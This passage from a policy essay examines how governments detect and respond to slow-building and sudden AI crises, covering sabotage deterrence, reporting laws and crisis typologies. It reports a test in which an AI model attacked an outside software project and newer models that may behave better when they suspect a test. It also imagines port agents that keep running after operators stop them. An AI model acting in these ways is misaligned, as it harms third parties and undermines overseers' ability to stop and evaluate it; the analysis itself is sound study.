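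The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" recalls mutual assured destruction, but sabotage requires a state to act earlier. The state has to act before the AI project does any damage, based on its own judgement of what the project will become, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable explosion.

Critics doubt that anyone would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that a state that watches its rival's chips and data centres may miss progress from better algorithms. David Abecassis, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), argues for clearer and earlier red lines, because a state that waits until AI systems are automating AI research may have too little time to respond. The Two Moonshots exercise supports these doubts. Its players, acting for the American government, had trouble judging whether an American company asking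 for their help had reached AGI, and a foreign government would know even less.

Suppose sabotaging a rival's AI project will stop working at some unknown point in the next 12 months, with every month equally likely. A state that waits six months has a 50 per cent chance of being too late, while a state that acts in the first month may attack a project that would never have threatened it. American officials faced a similar deadline during the Cuban missile crisis, but they could use aerial photographs to estimate roughly how close the missiles were to being ready.

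A defender of the proposal could answer that a state can start small by spoiling one training run. This costs money rather than lives, so the state does not need to be certain before it tries. But covert sabotage looks like an ordinary fault, so the victim may not realise that it has been warned, and then it will not be deterred. Once both sides expect sabotage, they may also mistake ordinary faults for attacks.

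In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that the United States should focus on avoiding disaster and keeping its options open, whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. A practical advantage of this approach is that a government can begin without knowing how far ahead its rival is.

### Two episodes in 2026

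Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. Many people wondered whether AI was involved. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. Microsoft said AI had not caused its own.

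Chance alone can produce five failures in a week, even though they look like a pattern. Suppose large organisations suffer an average of one outage of this size a week, a figure invented for this example. About one year in six would then include a week with five or more. Officials who counted each of those outages as a warning about AI would be adding up unrelated events, which is the opposite mistake to judging every incident separately.

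AI may still have played an indirect part. Organisations were hurrying to repair security flaws that AI had found, and hasty repairs can cause faults. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this kind of work. Neither "AI did it" nor "AI had nothing to do with it" was quite right, so an official who had to choose between them would have left out the most useful information.

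In the second episode, an AI model did misbehave. During a test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took hostile action against a real software project outside the test. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test, gave the model internet access and turned off some safeguards. It said no harm resulted, and published its findings in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

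The institute then replayed the scenario with newer Claude models. They attacked less often, but their output more often included statements that they were being tested. The newer models may be safer, or they may behave better when a scenario looks like a test. A lower attack rate fits both explanations, so an official could not use it alone to judge whether people were losing control of such systems.

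### Reporting deadlines and a channel to Beijing

American states have begun to set deadlines for reporting such events. Under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, large AI developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' November 2026 report *New York RAISE Act*. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

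Neither law covers a British government institute, and a first report to an official can be much shorter than a published investigation. Still, the July incident gives an idea of how long it takes to understand such events. The institute published its account at least two months after the test, even though it had set up the test itself and could replay it. A company reporting within 72 hours will often know what happened but not why.

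These deadlines are too long for a program that spreads at machine speed, because most of the damage would be done before the report arrived. For a danger that grows over months, either three days or 15 is short enough. The bigger problem is that both laws concern critical incidents, so a company may never report an odd event that looks minor, as every incident did in the example of the seven weak warnings.

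It also matters whether anybody sees all the reports. Suppose four of the seven incidents happen in the United States and three in China, and neither country tells the other. American officials then put the chance that control is slipping at 14 per cent, and Chinese officials put it at 7 per cent. If they shared their reports, both would put it at 56 per cent.

Players in every run of Robot Insurgency wanted international cooperation, including with China, and thought a back channel set up in advance would help. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could be most useful for small incidents that neither side would think of raising in an emergency. But each government would have to admit its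 own failures to a rival, and might suspect that the rival's reports were meant to make it slow down. Regular exchanges about minor faults would at least give both sides some practice in judging whether the other is telling the truth.

### One episode in Hermann's cube

Charles Hermann's cube can show how officials would see the same problem at different times. In one imagined episode, ports in many countries use the same AI agents to schedule ships and cranes.

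| Month | What officials know | Threat | Time | Awareness | Type of situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Agents at one port kept running after operators stopped them | Low | Extended | Surprise | Inertia |
| July | Seven ports have had similar incidents, and investigators suspect that operators are losing control | High | Extended | Anticipated | Deliberative |
| November | A rival state, whose own ports have stopped working, will attack the data centres that run the agents in 12 hours | High | Short | Surprise | Crisis |

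In January, no agency thinks the problem is its responsibility. The company installs a fix, and it is hard to get the problem onto the crowded agenda of anyone with the authority to act, as Hermann expected in such situations.

To get from inertia to deliberation, officials must come to expect these incidents and to see them as a serious threat. If they see the threat first, the situation becomes innovative, and they look widely for a solution. If they get used to the incidents first, it becomes routinized, and they handle each new case like the last one. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. If so, the routinized path is more likely, and a situation can stay routinized for years.

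By July, officials in this example have seen the danger and have months to bargain over what to do. The transport ministry might want to keep the agents and monitor them, because the ports no longer have enough staff to work by hand, while the security services want to remove them. Both positions are reasonable, and officials have no deadline for choosing between them.

The ultimatum in November surprises the government even though it has studied the problem for months, because it planned for the agents to fail, not for another state to threaten it. If it had prepared a reply, the situation would be reflexive instead. Hermann's experiment suggests that preparation might not make the day calmer, but it could save the hours officials would otherwise spend working out how to run the ports without the agents.

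### From a slow build-up to a sudden deadline

The port example suggests that slow and fast AI crises may be stages of the same process. Hermann's essay includes a real case of this. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, three or four years earlier than the American government had expected, and it soon became clear that the Communists would win the civil war in China. American officials responded by drafting NSC-68, a document that recommended large increases in military spending. The Truman administration argued about it through the spring of 1950 and settled the debate only in June, when North Korea attacked the South and officials had just days to respond.

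How long leaders have to decide at the end of a slow build-up depends largely on when people notice the problem. Suppose an AI problem becomes impossible to reverse after 12 months. A government that recognises it after three months has nine left to act, while one that recognises it three days before the end has three days. Boin and colleagues see some reason for optimism in creeping crises, because they give authorities time that a sudden crisis would not. But leaders who waste that time are in a worse position than leaders who never had it, because the public will ask why they did nothing and will trust them less when they have to act.

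Some slow dangers, however, never lead to an ultimatum. People might hand over so many tasks to AI systems, and forget so many of the skills involved, that they could no longer take the work back, and nobody could say when this became true. A rival's lead might also grow until nobody could challenge it, without any attack or announcement. In such cases, no final crisis would settle the debate as Korea did.

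A government that takes this possibility seriously can set itself deadlines. For example, it could decide in advance that a third unexplained incident with the same system will lead to a review within 30 days by officials with the power to suspend the system. Any such number is somewhat arbitrary, and most of these reviews would probably find nothing wrong. But they would make officials decide while switching the system off would still cause little disruption, and before a rival or an accident forces them to.
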